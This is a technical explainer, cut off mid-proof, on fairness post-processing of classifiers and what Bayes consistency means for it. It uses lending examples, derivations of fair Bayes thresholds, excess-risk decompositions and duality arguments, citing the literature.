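# Bayes consistency of fairness post-processing algorithms: what it requires and how it is proved

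## How fairness post-processing works

A classifier is a rule, learned from past records, that sorts cases into classes. A bank might use one to sort loan applicants into those who will probably repay and those who probably will not. Fairness post-processing adjusts the classifier's decisions after training so that they meet a numerical standard for how different groups fare, such as equal approval rates for men and women. It does not alter the trained model, only how the model's score for each person becomes a decision.

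Fairness post-processing usually reduces accuracy, and much of the theory concerns whether a given method reduces it more than necessary. A post-processor is Bayes consistent if, as data accumulate, its decisions become fair and its error approaches the lowest level that any fair rule could reach.

### From an application to a decision

An applicant gives a lender her income, debts and repayment history, which are her features, X. She also belongs to a group, A, which is 0 or 1 here and might stand for sex or ethnicity. Her label, Y, is 1 if she will repay and 0 if she will default, and nobody can observe it yet. A model fitted to old loans turns her features into a score of, say, 0.8. The lender approves the loan because the score is above a threshold of 0.5. The decision is Ŷ, with Ŷ = 1 for approval.

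The score is an estimate of the regression function, the true probability of repayment given everything the lender can see:

η(x, a) = P(Y = 1 | X = x, A = a)

If η is 0.8 for this applicant, then 80 of every 100 people from her group with exactly her features repay.

A lender who knew η could minimise mistakes easily. Approving someone is a mistake with probability 1 − η, and refusing is a mistake with probability η, so approval is the better bet exactly when η exceeds 1/2. That gives the Bayes classifier, the most accurate rule possible:

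f*(x, a) = 1 if η(x, a) > 1/2, and 0 otherwise

The rule approves an applicant with η = 0.8 and refuses one with η = 0.4. Even this rule makes mistakes. Its error rate, the Bayes error, is the average over all applicants of the smaller of η and 1 − η. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) starts from this formula. The threshold of 1/2 depends on counting both kinds of mistake as equally bad. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out in their textbook chapter *Classification* that if wrong approvals are much worse than wrong refusals, the threshold should go up.

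Suppose that 100 people apply from each group, that every applicant scores either 0.8 or 0.4, and that the scores are exactly right. In group 1, 60 people score 0.8 and 40 score 0.4. In group 0, 25 score 0.8 and 75 score 0.4. The lender applies the threshold of 1/2 to everyone and approves 60% of group 1 and 25% of group 0. The approval rates differ because the two groups have different distributions of η, and no improvement to the model would close the gap. The expected number of mistakes is 63 in 200 decisions, an error rate of 31.5%.

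Real lending data show a similar pattern, and the scores are also imperfect. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, examined 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. Lenders commonly used a cutoff of 620 for prime-rate loans. At that cutoff, among people who would not have defaulted, black people were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people. The scores also predicted default more accurately for the white majority than for the minority groups.

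### What counts as fair

Three criteria recur throughout the theory. Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive decisions:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0)

A lender meets it by approving 60% of each group, whoever would have repaid. Equal opportunity makes the same demand only among people whose true label is 1:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 0)

These are the groups' true positive rates. A lender meets the criterion if, say, three in four of the people who would repay get a loan in either group. Equalised odds keeps that condition and adds the matching one for false positive rates:

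P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = 0)

People who would default must then also have the same chance of a loan in either group.

Exact equality is a strict requirement, so most methods limit the disparity, the size of the gap. For demographic parity the disparity is |P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0)|, which is 0.35 for the lender above. For the other criteria it is the gap between the corresponding rates. Equalised odds has two such gaps, and *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) uses the larger. The user picks a tolerance δ, the largest disparity allowed. The fair Bayes classifier, the counterpart of the Bayes classifier under this constraint, is the rule with the lowest error P(Ŷ ≠ Y) among all rules whose disparity is at most δ.

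The choice of criterion is disputed. Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity because it allows a lender to accept qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as the acceptance rates match. It also rules out perfect prediction whenever the groups have different rates of positive labels. In the example, 64 people in group 1 and 50 in group 0 would repay, so a lender with perfect foresight would violate demographic parity but satisfy equal opportunity and equalised odds. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that these two criteria depend on the recorded label, which may itself be unreliable or biased.

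Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) raise a more basic objection in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, which studies decisions to detain defendants before trial. A single threshold holds everyone to the same standard regardless of race, which they consider an important kind of equality in itself. Equalising group rates generally means giving up the single threshold, and their data from Broward County, Florida, showed that this could greatly reduce public safety.

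The loss from imposing each criterion varies from one population to another. In the credit data, Hardt and colleagues calculated that a race-blind cutoff kept 99.3% of the maximum profit, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalised odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Equalised odds reduced profit because it forces the lender to classify every group as poorly as the group that is hardest to predict.

### Why some fair rules toss a coin

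Suppose the lender with 200 applicants wants exact demographic parity and may set a separate threshold for each group. In group 0, a threshold can approve nobody, the 25 people at 0.8, or all 100. In group 1, it can approve nobody, 60 people, or all 100. The approval rates match only if everybody gets a loan or nobody does, and neither policy is useful. This happens because many people share a single score. Such a score is called an atom, and a threshold must approve or reject everyone who has it.

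A randomised classifier gets around this. It assigns each person a probability of approval and then draws the decision:

P(Ŷ = 1 | X = x, A = a) = f(x, a), where f(x, a) can be any number from 0 to 1

The lender can approve everyone at 0.8 and approve group 0 applicants at 0.4 with probability 7/15. On average, this adds 35 approvals and gives both groups a 60% approval rate. Of the 35 extra borrowers, 14 are expected to repay and 21 to default, which adds 7 expected mistakes and raises the error from 31.5% to 35%. No rule with exact parity has a lower error. The lender could also close the gap by refusing people in group 1 at 0.8, but each refusal adds 0.6 expected mistakes, while each extra approval at 0.4 adds 0.2.

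| Approval rate | Group 1 | Group 0, one threshold for all | Group 0, after post-processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among all applicants | 60% | 25% | 60% |
| Among those who would repay | 75% | 40% | 68% |
| Among those who would default | 33% | 10% | 52% |

The correction closes the approval gap and shrinks the gap among people who would repay, but it reverses the gap among defaulters, so a group 0 defaulter now has a better chance of a loan than a group 1 defaulter. To achieve equal opportunity, the lender would approve group 0 applicants at 0.4 with probability 7/12, which brings the group's true positive rate to 75%. Matching the false positive rates takes a probability of 7/27. Because these probabilities differ, the lender can't achieve equalised odds without also changing its decisions in group 1.

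If scores are continuously distributed, a lender can satisfy demographic parity or equal opportunity without randomising, by adjusting each group's threshold until the relevant rates match. Equalised odds usually still requires randomisation, because each group has two rates to match and only one threshold to adjust. Hardt and colleagues use two thresholds per group. People above both get the loan, people below both do not, and those in between get it with some probability.

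Randomising decisions does not always reduce accuracy. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Debiasing Trained Machine Learning Models* (Alabdulmohsin and Lucic, 2021) gives an example population with three types of people, whose η is 0, 1/2 and 1. Everyone with η = 1/2 belongs to the same group, and the best rule under demographic parity approves them with probability 7/10. Either decision about them is wrong half the time, so the error is the same as without the fairness constraint. On that population, no deterministic rule can satisfy demographic parity with the same error. Randomising can be uncomfortable in practice because two people with identical files can get different decisions.

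### Using the group, or not

The lender's correction is group-aware because it treats an applicant at 0.4 differently according to her group. Such a rule has the form f(x, a). A group-blind rule has the form f(x), so two applicants with the same features have the same chance of approval regardless of group. *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (Hou and Zhang, 2024) allows a group-blind method to use group membership in the training data, but not when making decisions. This restriction often comes from law or contract. The US Supreme Court, for instance, has barred universities from using race in admissions.

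Leaving out the group variable does not by itself make decisions fair, because a model can reconstruct it from many features that each correlate weakly with it. *Classification* gives the example of visits to the website Pinterest, which correlated slightly with being female when the text was written. That one feature reveals little about a person's gender, but a whole browsing history can predict it fairly well.

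A lender using a group-blind post-processor therefore needs a second model to predict group membership. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, showed that the best correction under demographic parity is one constant threshold per group when the rule can use group membership. When it can't, the threshold varies from person to person, depending on how strongly their features point to one group.

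### Why correct the output

Pre-processing, one of two alternatives to post-processing, changes the data before training. One version, from Zeng and colleagues, samples more records from some combinations of group and label and fewer from others, so that the ordinary Bayes classifier for the altered data matches the fair Bayes classifier for the real population. This is convenient because the training procedure stays the same, but some disparity can remain.

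In-processing changes how the model is trained, commonly by adding a penalty for disparity to the training objective. Disparity depends on yes-or-no decisions, so it is often non-convex, or not even differentiable, in the model's parameters, and standard optimisers handle such functions badly. Developers often substitute a smoother function, called a surrogate, but a good value of the surrogate does not guarantee a small disparity. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026) examines when minimising the surrogate still recovers the best classifier for the original objective. Other in-processing methods avoid the surrogate by retraining the classifier many times, which Alabdulmohsin and Lucic consider too computationally demanding for deep neural networks.

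Post-processing needs one ordinary training run. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) describes FairBayes, which fits a standard model for each group, estimates the unknown quantities in the formula for the fair Bayes classifier, and substitutes them into it. If the lender later wants a stricter tolerance, only the thresholds have to change. Post-processing also works on a black box, a model whose insides the user cannot see or alter, so it may be the only option for a company that buys predictions from an outside service.

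A post-processor of η can do as well as the best fair rule that uses all the features, even though it uses only η and the group. Hardt and colleagues show this by converting any rule that uses the full features into a post-processor. They replace each applicant's features with those of a random person who has the same η and group, then apply the rule to the substitute. The new procedure is a post-processor because it uses only the applicant's η and group. It has exactly the same error and group rates as the original rule because, once η is fixed, the other features carry no further information about whether she repays.

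The argument assumes access to η itself. Woodworth and colleagues showed in 2017 that post-processing can be suboptimal, which Alabdulmohsin and Lucic attribute to a setting where the post-processor sees only the model's yes-or-no predictions. A score that estimates η badly is also a problem. Hardt and colleagues advise a lender who can still collect better features or more data to do so before correcting the output.

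People adjusted outputs for fairness before anyone had shown that it could be optimal. Menon and Williamson cite Calders and Verwer, who in 2010 proposed modifying the output of naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, without guarantees. In 2016 Hardt and colleagues gave the argument above and a general method for adjusting scores. A year later Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that the best rules under demographic parity, and under equal false positive rates, are thresholds that differ by group, and Menon and Williamson derived optimal rules for approximate fairness. These results describe the ideal rule for a known population, and Menon and Williamson left the consistency of their estimated version to future work. *Leveraging Labeled and Unlabeled Data for Consistent Fair Binary Classification* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2020; first appeared in 2019) gave an early consistency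 proof for a post-processor, under equal opportunity. Some training-time methods already had consistency results, for restricted families of classifiers. In 2021 Alabdulmohsin and Lucic proved consistency for a randomised post-processor under demographic parity. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) proves consistency for problems with more than two classes. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) finds the optimal rule under sufficiency, which requires approvals to be right equally often in every group, and refusals likewise. Sharma and colleagues estimate the best achievable trade-off between error and disparity from probabilities and group membership alone, to give developers a benchmark for their own methods.

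## What a Bayes consistency claim says

Bayes consistency is a property of a procedure, not of a single classifier. The lender runs the procedure on records of past applicants and gets a fitted rule, f̂. Other records would have led to a slightly different rule, so the error and disparity of f̂ both depend on chance. Consistency describes how the error and disparity behave as the number of records grows.

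### Two limits

Write R(f) for the error of a rule f on new applicants, which most papers call its risk, and Δ(f) for its disparity. Chzhen and colleagues, who require exact equal opportunity, aim for a procedure with two properties:

E[Δ(f̂)] → 0  and  E[R(f̂)] → R(f*₀)

Here f*₀ is the fair Bayes classifier at tolerance 0, and E averages over the samples the lender might have drawn. The method fits the score on labelled records and sets the thresholds on unlabelled ones, so both samples have to grow. If the tolerance δ is above 0, the fitted classifier is compared with f*_δ, the fair Bayes classifier at that tolerance, and only the disparity above δ has to go to zero.

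Bayes consistency requires both limits. A procedure that approves everyone regardless of the data has zero disparity at every sample size under all three fairness criteria. In the lender's population of 200, its error is 43%, compared with 35% for the fair Bayes classifier under exact demographic parity, and more data does not reduce the difference.

The ordinary procedure, which learns η and applies a threshold of 1/2, fails in the opposite way. Its error converges to 31.5%, but its disparity stays at 0.35. Requiring the error to converge to exactly 35% would not ensure a low disparity. If the lender makes its 35 extra loans to group 1 applicants with η = 0.4 instead of group 0 applicants with the same η, each loan still adds 0.2 expected mistakes, so the error is again 35%. But group 1's approval rate rises to 95%, and the disparity doubles to 0.70.

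*Consistent Multiclass Algorithms for Complex Metrics and Constraints* (Narasimhan, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2022) uses the same two conditions for a much broader class of problems. The objective and constraints can be any functions of the confusion matrix, the table of how often each true label occurs with each decision.

In this literature, "consistent" can also refer to Fisher consistency, which *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* studies. A surrogate loss is Fisher consistent if minimising it over the whole population recovers the best classifier. This definition doesn't involve sampling, so a Fisher-consistent loss is at most one part of a Bayes consistent procedure.

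### What the error converges to

How demanding the error limit is depends on the comparator, the rule on its right-hand side. Chzhen and colleagues compare with the best exactly fair rule. Many later results allow a tolerance, whose meaning depends on how disparity is measured. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* compares each group's rate with the overall rate, not with the other group's. If the two groups are equally large, a tolerance of 0.05 on that scale permits a gap of 0.10 between the two groups' rates.

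Some comparators only have to be fair on the training sample, as in the 2021 theorem of Alabdulmohsin and Lucic. Taken literally, this is a very weak requirement. A rule that refuses everyone in the sample and applies a threshold of 1/2 to everyone else is perfectly fair on the sample. If the features are continuous, almost no new applicant will match a sampled one, so the rule has the unconstrained Bayes error and all of the original disparity. A comparator like this makes sense only within a restricted family of rules, such as group thresholds, and it requires a separate bound on disparity in the population, which Alabdulmohsin and Lucic do prove. *Fair Classification via Unconstrained Optimization* (2020), which analyses an earlier version of the method, instead compares against the best of all predictors that satisfy the fairness rule.

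It also matters whether the comparator may randomise. If nothing in the lender's files distinguishes applicants with the same score, a lender who can't randomise must treat everyone alike to reach exact demographic parity, with an error of at least 43%. A procedure whose error converged to 43% would be consistent relative to deterministic rules, but its error would be 8 percentage points higher than that of the best randomised rule. Chzhen and colleagues use a deterministic comparator but assume that η has no atoms, which removes the difference. Allowing some disparity does not necessarily remove it. In the three-type population that Alabdulmohsin and Lucic constructed, the best rule must randomise at any tolerance below 12/70, or about 0.17.

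Access to the group can matter just as much. Group-blind rules are a subset of group-aware rules, so the best group-blind rule can't have a lower error than the best group-aware rule. If the lender's files show only whether an applicant is at 0.8 or 0.4, approving the two kinds of applicant at different rates always produces a gap between the groups, because group 1 has more people at 0.8. Exact parity therefore requires the same approval rate for both kinds, and the best group-blind rule is to approve everyone, with an error of 43%. Chzhen and colleagues describe a group-blind version of their method but leave open whether it is consistent. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* gives a consistency result for a group-blind post-processor, relative to group-blind rules.

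### Excess risk when unfair rules can win

Consistency proofs usually work with the excess risk, the error of the fitted rule minus the error of the comparator. In ordinary classification the excess risk can't be negative, because no rule has a lower error than the Bayes classifier, so it is enough to find an upper bound that shrinks to 0.

Under a fairness constraint, excess risk is measured against the best fair rule, which an unfair rule can beat. The lender's threshold of 1/2, for example, has an excess risk of −3.5 percentage points. An upper bound on excess risk is therefore weak evidence, and positive and negative excess risks can cancel in an average. If a procedure produced that unfair rule on half of all samples and a fair rule with an error of 38.5% on the other half, its average excess risk would be 0.

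Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity*, introduced a replacement that is never negative. It starts from a formula for the ordinary excess risk. Approving a person instead of refusing them changes the expected number of mistakes by (1 − η) − η, or 1 − 2η. If p_a is group a's share of the population, then

R(f) − R(f*_δ) = Σ_a p_a · E[(f − f*_δ)(1 − 2η) | A = a]

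The term 1 − 2η equals 2(1/2 − η), so the formula weights each changed decision by how far η is from 1/2. But 1/2 is the wrong reference point for a fair rule. Under demographic parity the fair Bayes classifier has a threshold of T₁ = 1/2 + t/(2p₁) for group 1, the group with the higher approval rate, and T₀ = 1/2 − t/(2p₀) for group 0. The number t is the multiplier, which is 0 when the fairness rule costs no accuracy. The fairness-aware excess risk uses these thresholds in place of 1/2:

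d(f) = 2 Σ_a p_a · E[(f − f*_δ)(T_a − η) | A = a]

The product of f − f*_δ and T_a − η is never negative. If a person's η is above their group's threshold T_a, the fair Bayes classifier f*_δ approves them with certainty, so f − f*_δ is zero or negative, and T_a − η is negative. If η is below the threshold, f*_δ rejects them with certainty, so f − f*_δ is zero or positive, and T_a − η is positive.

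Multiplying out the thresholds gives the relation to ordinary risk. The quantity 2p_a(T_a − η) is p_a(1 − 2η) plus t for group 1, and p_a(1 − 2η) minus t for group 0. The first part adds up to the ordinary excess risk. The t terms add up to t times the difference between the approval gaps of f and f*_δ. Let D(f) be the approval rate of group 1 minus that of group 0. When the constraint binds, D(f*_δ) = δ, and

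R(f) − R(f*_δ) = d(f) + t · [δ − D(f)]

The multiplier t is the most extra error worth accepting for each unit reduction in disparity. In the lender's population, at zero tolerance, t is 0.1 and the thresholds are 0.6 and 0.4, so narrowing the approval gap by one percentage point is worth at most a tenth of a percentage point of extra error.

| Rule | Error | Gap D(f) | Ordinary excess risk | Price of the gap, t · D(f) | Fairness-aware excess risk |
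|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair Bayes classifier | 35% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Threshold of 1/2 for everyone | 31.5% | 0.35 | −3.5 points | 3.5 points | 0 |
| Approve everyone | 43% | 0 | 8 points | 0 | 8 points |
| 35 extra loans in group 1 | 35% | 0.70 | 0 | 7 points | 7 points |

The unfair threshold of 1/2 also has a fairness-aware excess risk of 0. It differs from the fair Bayes classifier only for group 0 applicants at 0.4, and because 0.4 is that group's threshold, those decisions add nothing to the risk. So when a threshold falls on an atom, a vanishing fairness-aware excess risk does not guarantee a vanishing disparity, and a proof has to bound the disparity separately. Without atoms, only the fair Bayes classifier has a fairness-aware excess risk of 0, apart from changes that affect a zero fraction of people.

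The same problem affects methods that fix a penalty weight instead of the tolerance, such as the penalised objective in *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification*. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the lender would be indifferent between approving none, some or all of the group 0 applicants at 0.4. The gap could then be anywhere from 0.35 in favour of group 1 to 0.40 in favour of group 0.

*Fairness-aware Bayes optimal functional classification* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) extends the decomposition to equal opportunity and equal false positive rates. The features in this work are whole curves, such as a measurement taken over time. *Federated fairness-aware classification under differential privacy* (2026) uses the fairness-aware excess risk in a setting where several parties learn a classifier together under privacy limits.

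### What the decomposition settles

Because d(f) is never negative, an unfair rule can beat the fair Bayes classifier by at most t times its excess disparity. So if the disparity converges to the allowed level, the error can't converge to a value below the fair optimum. This is why Chzhen and colleagues can state their theorem as an inequality, with the limit of the expected error at most R(f*₀). They show that the multiplier in their setting is at most 2 in absolute value, so the expected error can fall below the fair optimum by at most twice the expected disparity. Since that disparity goes to 0, the limit equals R(f*₀).

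When the tolerance is positive and the constraint binds, a consistent procedure must also use the full tolerance. A lender with a tolerance of 0.10 that always kept the gap at 0.05 would have an error at least half a percentage point above the optimum, however much data it had. A safety margin is compatible with consistency only if it shrinks as the sample grows.

The decomposition also shows that, for a fixed comparator, a procedure that meets both limits in expectation also meets them in probability, and vice versa. Chzhen and colleagues prove convergence in expectation, meaning that the averages over samples converge. Alabdulmohsin and Lucic prove it in probability for the error, meaning that for any margin, the chance of missing the target by more than that margin goes to 0. Error and disparity both lie between 0 and 1, so convergence in probability to a fixed value implies convergence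 of the average. In the other direction, an average disparity of 0.01 means that at most one sample in ten gives a disparity of 0.1 or more, so if the average disparity goes to 0, the disparity also goes to 0 in probability. Average error is harder to interpret because of the cancellation described above, but cancellation requires unfair rules that beat the comparator, and their advantage goes to 0 along with the disparity.

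### Finite samples and imperfect scores

Consistency places no condition on any particular sample size. A procedure that approved everyone until it had a billion records, and then switched to an excellent method, would be Bayes consistent. A finite-sample bound applies at the sample size the lender actually has. Hu and colleagues prove, for instance, that with probability at least 1 − η′ the disparity of their classifier is at most

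δ + C·√(log(1/η′)/n)

where n is the number of records used to set the thresholds and C is a constant. To keep the disparity below δ itself, they run the method with a tolerance reduced by the second term. That margin shrinks with n, so it does not spoil consistency.

Bounds of this kind can be very loose. For two groups and 10,000 records, Alabdulmohsin and Lucic's bound guarantees with 95% probability that the disparity exceeds the tolerance by at most 0.39, which is more than the lender's gap of 0.35 before any correction. With a million records, this limit falls to 0.05.

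A finite-sample bound implies consistency if it covers both error and disparity and its extra terms go to 0 as the sample grows. Chzhen and colleagues could have stated their result as such a bound, but they stated a limit because the speed of convergence depends on how well the score estimates η, which varies greatly between problems. Hou and Zhang bound the excess risk at finite sample sizes by adding a margin condition, which requires most people to lie far from the decision boundary.

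Some theorems hold the score fixed and let only the post-processing sample grow. The error then converges to that of the best fair rule that uses only the score and the group, and this error may be well above that of the fair Bayes classifier. Xian, Yin and Zhao (2022), in *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing*, treat the two targets separately. Their finite-sample theorems compare the estimated rule with the best fair rule derived from the given score, assuming that the score is calibrated within groups. A separate theorem bounds the loss their method incurs from an imperfect score under demographic parity. With two classes, the loss relative to the fair Bayes classifier is at most twice the L1 error of the score, which is the average absolute difference between the score and η. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) makes the same separation for numerical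 predictions. Its risk bound compares the estimated rule with the ideal fair correction of a given black-box model.

Suppose the lender buys a score that gives each applicant the average repayment rate of their group, 0.64 for group 1 and 0.50 for group 0. The score is calibrated within groups, but it doesn't distinguish between members of the same group. Approving everyone is the best rule that uses only this score and the group and satisfies exact demographic parity. A post-processor applied to this score would converge to an error of 43% instead of 35%, and only a better score could reduce the error.

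## Deriving the best possible fair classifier

The demographic parity thresholds, 1/2 + t/(2p₁) and 1/2 − t/(2p₀), come from minimising error subject to a constraint on disparity, over all rules f(x, a) with values from 0 to 1. Error and disparity are both linear in f, so the solution has an explicit formula.

### Error and disparity are linear in the rule

Refusing everybody has an error of E[η], and approving a person instead adds 1 − 2η expected mistakes. A rule that approves with probability f therefore has the error

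R(f) = E[η] + E[f · (1 − 2η)]

The cost of one approval doesn't depend on what the rule does with other people.

Disparity works the same way. Under demographic parity, give each person in group 1 the weight w = 1/p₁ and each person in group 0 the weight w = −1/p₀. The gap in approval rates is then

D(f) = E[f · w]

Equal opportunity compares approval rates among people whose label is 1, which the rule can't see. But among people with given features and group, a fraction η have label 1, so the true positive rate depends only on f and η:

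P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = E[f · η | A = a] / E[η | A = a]

The gap in true positive rates is again E[f · w], now with w = η/q₁ in group 1 and w = −η/q₀ in group 0, where q_a = P(Y = 1, A = a) is the share of the whole population that is in group a and has label 1. For false positive rates, 1 − η replaces η, and r_a = P(Y = 0, A = a) replaces q_a.

Zeng and colleagues call any disparity of the form E[f · w] linear, and their results cover all such disparities. Sufficiency is not linear because it is defined by how often approvals are correct, and calculating that means dividing by the number of approvals, which depends on f.

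### The duality proof

Start with exact fairness, D(f) = 0. Attach a multiplier t to the constraint and add it to the error:

L(f, t) = R(f) + t · D(f)

For a fair rule the second term is zero, so L equals the error whatever t is. For every t, the smallest value of L over all rules, fair or unfair, is therefore a lower bound on the error of the best fair rule. This fact is called weak duality.

The lower bound is easy to compute. Substituting the two linear formulas gives

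L(f, t) = E[η] − E[f · (2η − 1 − t·w)]

Nothing now ties one person's decision to another's, so the minimisation can go person by person. L is smallest if the rule approves everyone whose bracket is positive and refuses everyone whose bracket is negative. If the bracket is exactly zero, either decision will do. Call this rule f_t:

f_t(x, a) = 1 if η > 1/2 + t·w/2, and 0 if η is below that value

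Putting f_t back into L gives the lower bound as a function of t alone. Write (z)₊ for z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Then

g(t) = E[η] − E[(2η − 1 − t·w)₊]

The most useful bound is the highest one. The function g is concave, because it subtracts an average of convex functions, so it peaks wherever its slope is zero. Each approved person adds w to the slope and each refused person adds nothing, so the slope is E[f_t · w], which is D(f_t), the disparity of f_t. At the best multiplier, g′(t) = 0, so f_t is fair even though the minimisation did not require it.

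Let t* be that multiplier. Since D(f_t*) = 0, f_t* is fair and its error R(f_t*) equals g(t*). Every fair rule has error at least g(t*), so none has a lower error than f_t*. The difference between the best lower bound and the lowest error a fair rule can achieve is called the duality gap, and here it is zero.

Chzhen and colleagues prove their equal opportunity result with these steps. But t* might not exist, because the slope of g could jump from positive to negative without ever being zero. They rule this out by assuming that the distribution of η has no atoms within either group. A small change in a threshold then changes the decision for only a small fraction of people, so D(f_t) changes continuously and has to pass through zero as it goes from positive to negative.

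By the same argument, with a tolerance δ, D(f_t) = δ when the ordinary Bayes classifier favours group 1 by more than δ. If the Bayes classifier is already within the tolerance, t is 0. Zeng and colleagues show that D(f_t) never increases as t rises, and that the error never falls as t moves away from 0. The right multiplier is therefore the one closest to 0 that brings the disparity within the tolerance. Finding it means searching over a single number, however many features the model uses. Plug-in methods run the same search on data.

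### The thresholds

Solving the inequality η > 1/2 + t·w/2 for η gives one threshold per group under each criterion:

| Criterion | Group 1 threshold | Group 0 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 1/2 + t/(2p₁) | 1/2 − t/(2p₀) |
| Equal opportunity | q₁/(2q₁ − t) | q₀/(2q₀ + t) |
| Equal false positive rates | (r₁ + t)/(2r₁ + t) | (r₀ − t)/(2r₀ − t) |

Each criterion has its own t. The corollary in which Zeng and colleagues list the formulas prints the demographic parity shift as t/p_a, but their general theorem and the corollary's own definition of t both give t/(2p_a).

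Under demographic parity, the smaller group's threshold moves further. If group 1 is 90% of applicants and t is 0.05, group 1's threshold rises to about 0.53 and group 0's falls to 0.25. Changing one decision shifts the approval rate more in a small group than in a large one, so it closes more of the gap. This justifies accepting applicants in the small group who are less likely to repay.

Chzhen and colleagues state the equal opportunity rule, their Proposition 2.3, in a slightly different form. The rule approves in group 1 when

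1 ≤ η · (2 − t/q₁)

and in group 0 when

1 ≤ η · (2 + t/q₀)

with t chosen so that the two true positive rates match. Here the multiplier rescales η instead of shifting the threshold by a fixed amount. An applicant with η = 0.9 contributes nine times as much to her group's true positive rate as one with η = 0.1, so the adjustment is proportional to η. Chzhen and colleagues note that Hardt and colleagues had not given an explicit threshold.

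The proposition also assumes that some people in each group have η of at least 1/2, which keeps the multiplier t bounded. If t were 2q₁ or more, the first condition would fail for everyone in group 1, so that group's true positive rate would be 0. Group 0's threshold would be below 1/2, so its true positive rate would be above 0, and the rule would be unfair. So t is less than 2q₁, which is at most 2. The same argument with the groups swapped shows that t is greater than −2, so a method that estimates t only has to search between −2 and 2.

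The derivation so far weights wrong approvals and wrong refusals equally. If we instead weight wrong approvals by c and wrong refusals by 1 − c, the rule of Zeng and colleagues becomes η > c + t·w, with t on a different scale.

### A worked example

Suppose two groups have equal size, with η uniform on [0, 1] in group 1 and on [0, 0.8] in group 0. Neither distribution has atoms.

The ordinary Bayes classifier uses a threshold of 1/2 and approves 50% of group 1 and 37.5% of group 0, a gap of 1/8. Its error is 0.25 in group 1 and 0.2875 in group 0, or 0.2688 overall.

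For exact demographic parity, p₁ and p₀ are both 1/2, so the thresholds are 1/2 + t for group 1 and 1/2 − t for group 0. Group 1's approval rate is 1/2 − t and group 0's is (0.3 + t)/0.8. These are equal when t = 1/18, which gives thresholds of 5/9 and 4/9 and a common approval rate of 4/9.

In group 1, the rule now refuses applicants with η between 1/2 and 5/9, who are 1/18 of the group. Refusing an applicant instead of approving them adds 2η − 1 expected mistakes, which averages 1/18 over this range, so the group's error rises by 1/324. In group 0, the rule now approves applicants with η between 4/9 and 1/2, who are 5/72 of the group. Each of these approvals also adds 1/18 of a mistake on average, so the group's error rises by 5/1296. Averaged over the two groups, the error rises by 1/288, from 0.2688 to 0.2722.

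Other fair rules have a higher error. The lender could leave group 1 alone and lower group 0's threshold to 0.4, which raises the error by 1/160. Raising only group 1's threshold, to 0.625, raises the error by 1/128. The optimal rule adjusts both thresholds so that the last person affected in each group adds the same expected error. Someone at 5/9 in group 1 and someone at 4/9 in group 0 each add 1/9 of an expected mistake.

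Looser tolerances are much cheaper:

| Tolerance | Multiplier t | Thresholds (group 1, group 0) | Approval rates (group 1, group 0) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 or more | 0 | 0.500, 0.500 | 50.0%, 37.5% | 0.2688 |
| 1/16 | 1/36 | 0.528, 0.472 | 47.2%, 41.0% | 0.2696 |
| 0 | 1/18 | 0.556, 0.444 | 44.4%, 44.4% | 0.2722 |

Halving the gap raises the error only a quarter as much as closing it. Zeng and colleagues prove more generally that, for any linear disparity, the lowest achievable error is a convex function of the tolerance. They explain this using t(δ), the multiplier at tolerance δ. If the tolerance falls from δ₂ to δ₁, the lowest achievable error rises by at least t(δ₂)·(δ₂ − δ₁) and at most t(δ₁)·(δ₂ − δ₁). The multiplier is therefore the rate at which this error rises as the tolerance is tightened. In the example, it rises in a straight line from 0 at a tolerance of 1/8 to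 1/18 at a tolerance of 0. The total increase in error is the area of the triangle under that line, ½ · 1/18 · 1/8, which is 1/288 as before.

Equal opportunity gives the same classifier here. Its multiplier is 0.05, and the formulas in the table of thresholds again give 5/9 and 4/9. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 56/81, or about 69%. This happens because, for these two uniform distributions, a pair of thresholds matches true positive rates exactly when it matches approval rates. The false positive rates still differ, at 20% for group 1 and 28% for group 0, so the rule does not satisfy equalised odds.

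### The Neyman–Pearson route

Zeng and colleagues reach the same classifier through the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests. The lemma identifies the test most likely to reject a false hypothesis, given a fixed chance of rejecting a true one. This test ranks possible observations by how much more likely they are if the hypothesis is false than if it is true, and rejects the hypothesis for those at the top. Fair classification has the same structure, since it maximises accuracy subject to a limit on disparity.

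The generalised lemma concerns a rule f that maximises E[f · φ₀] subject to E[f · φ₁] = b, where φ₀ and φ₁ are any two functions of a person's features and group. Suppose a rule f* meets the constraint and, for some number c, approves everyone with φ₀ > c·φ₁ and refuses everyone with φ₀ < c·φ₁. Then f* is optimal. To see this, compare it with any other rule f that meets the constraint. For every person,

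(f* − f) · (φ₀ − c·φ₁) ≥ 0

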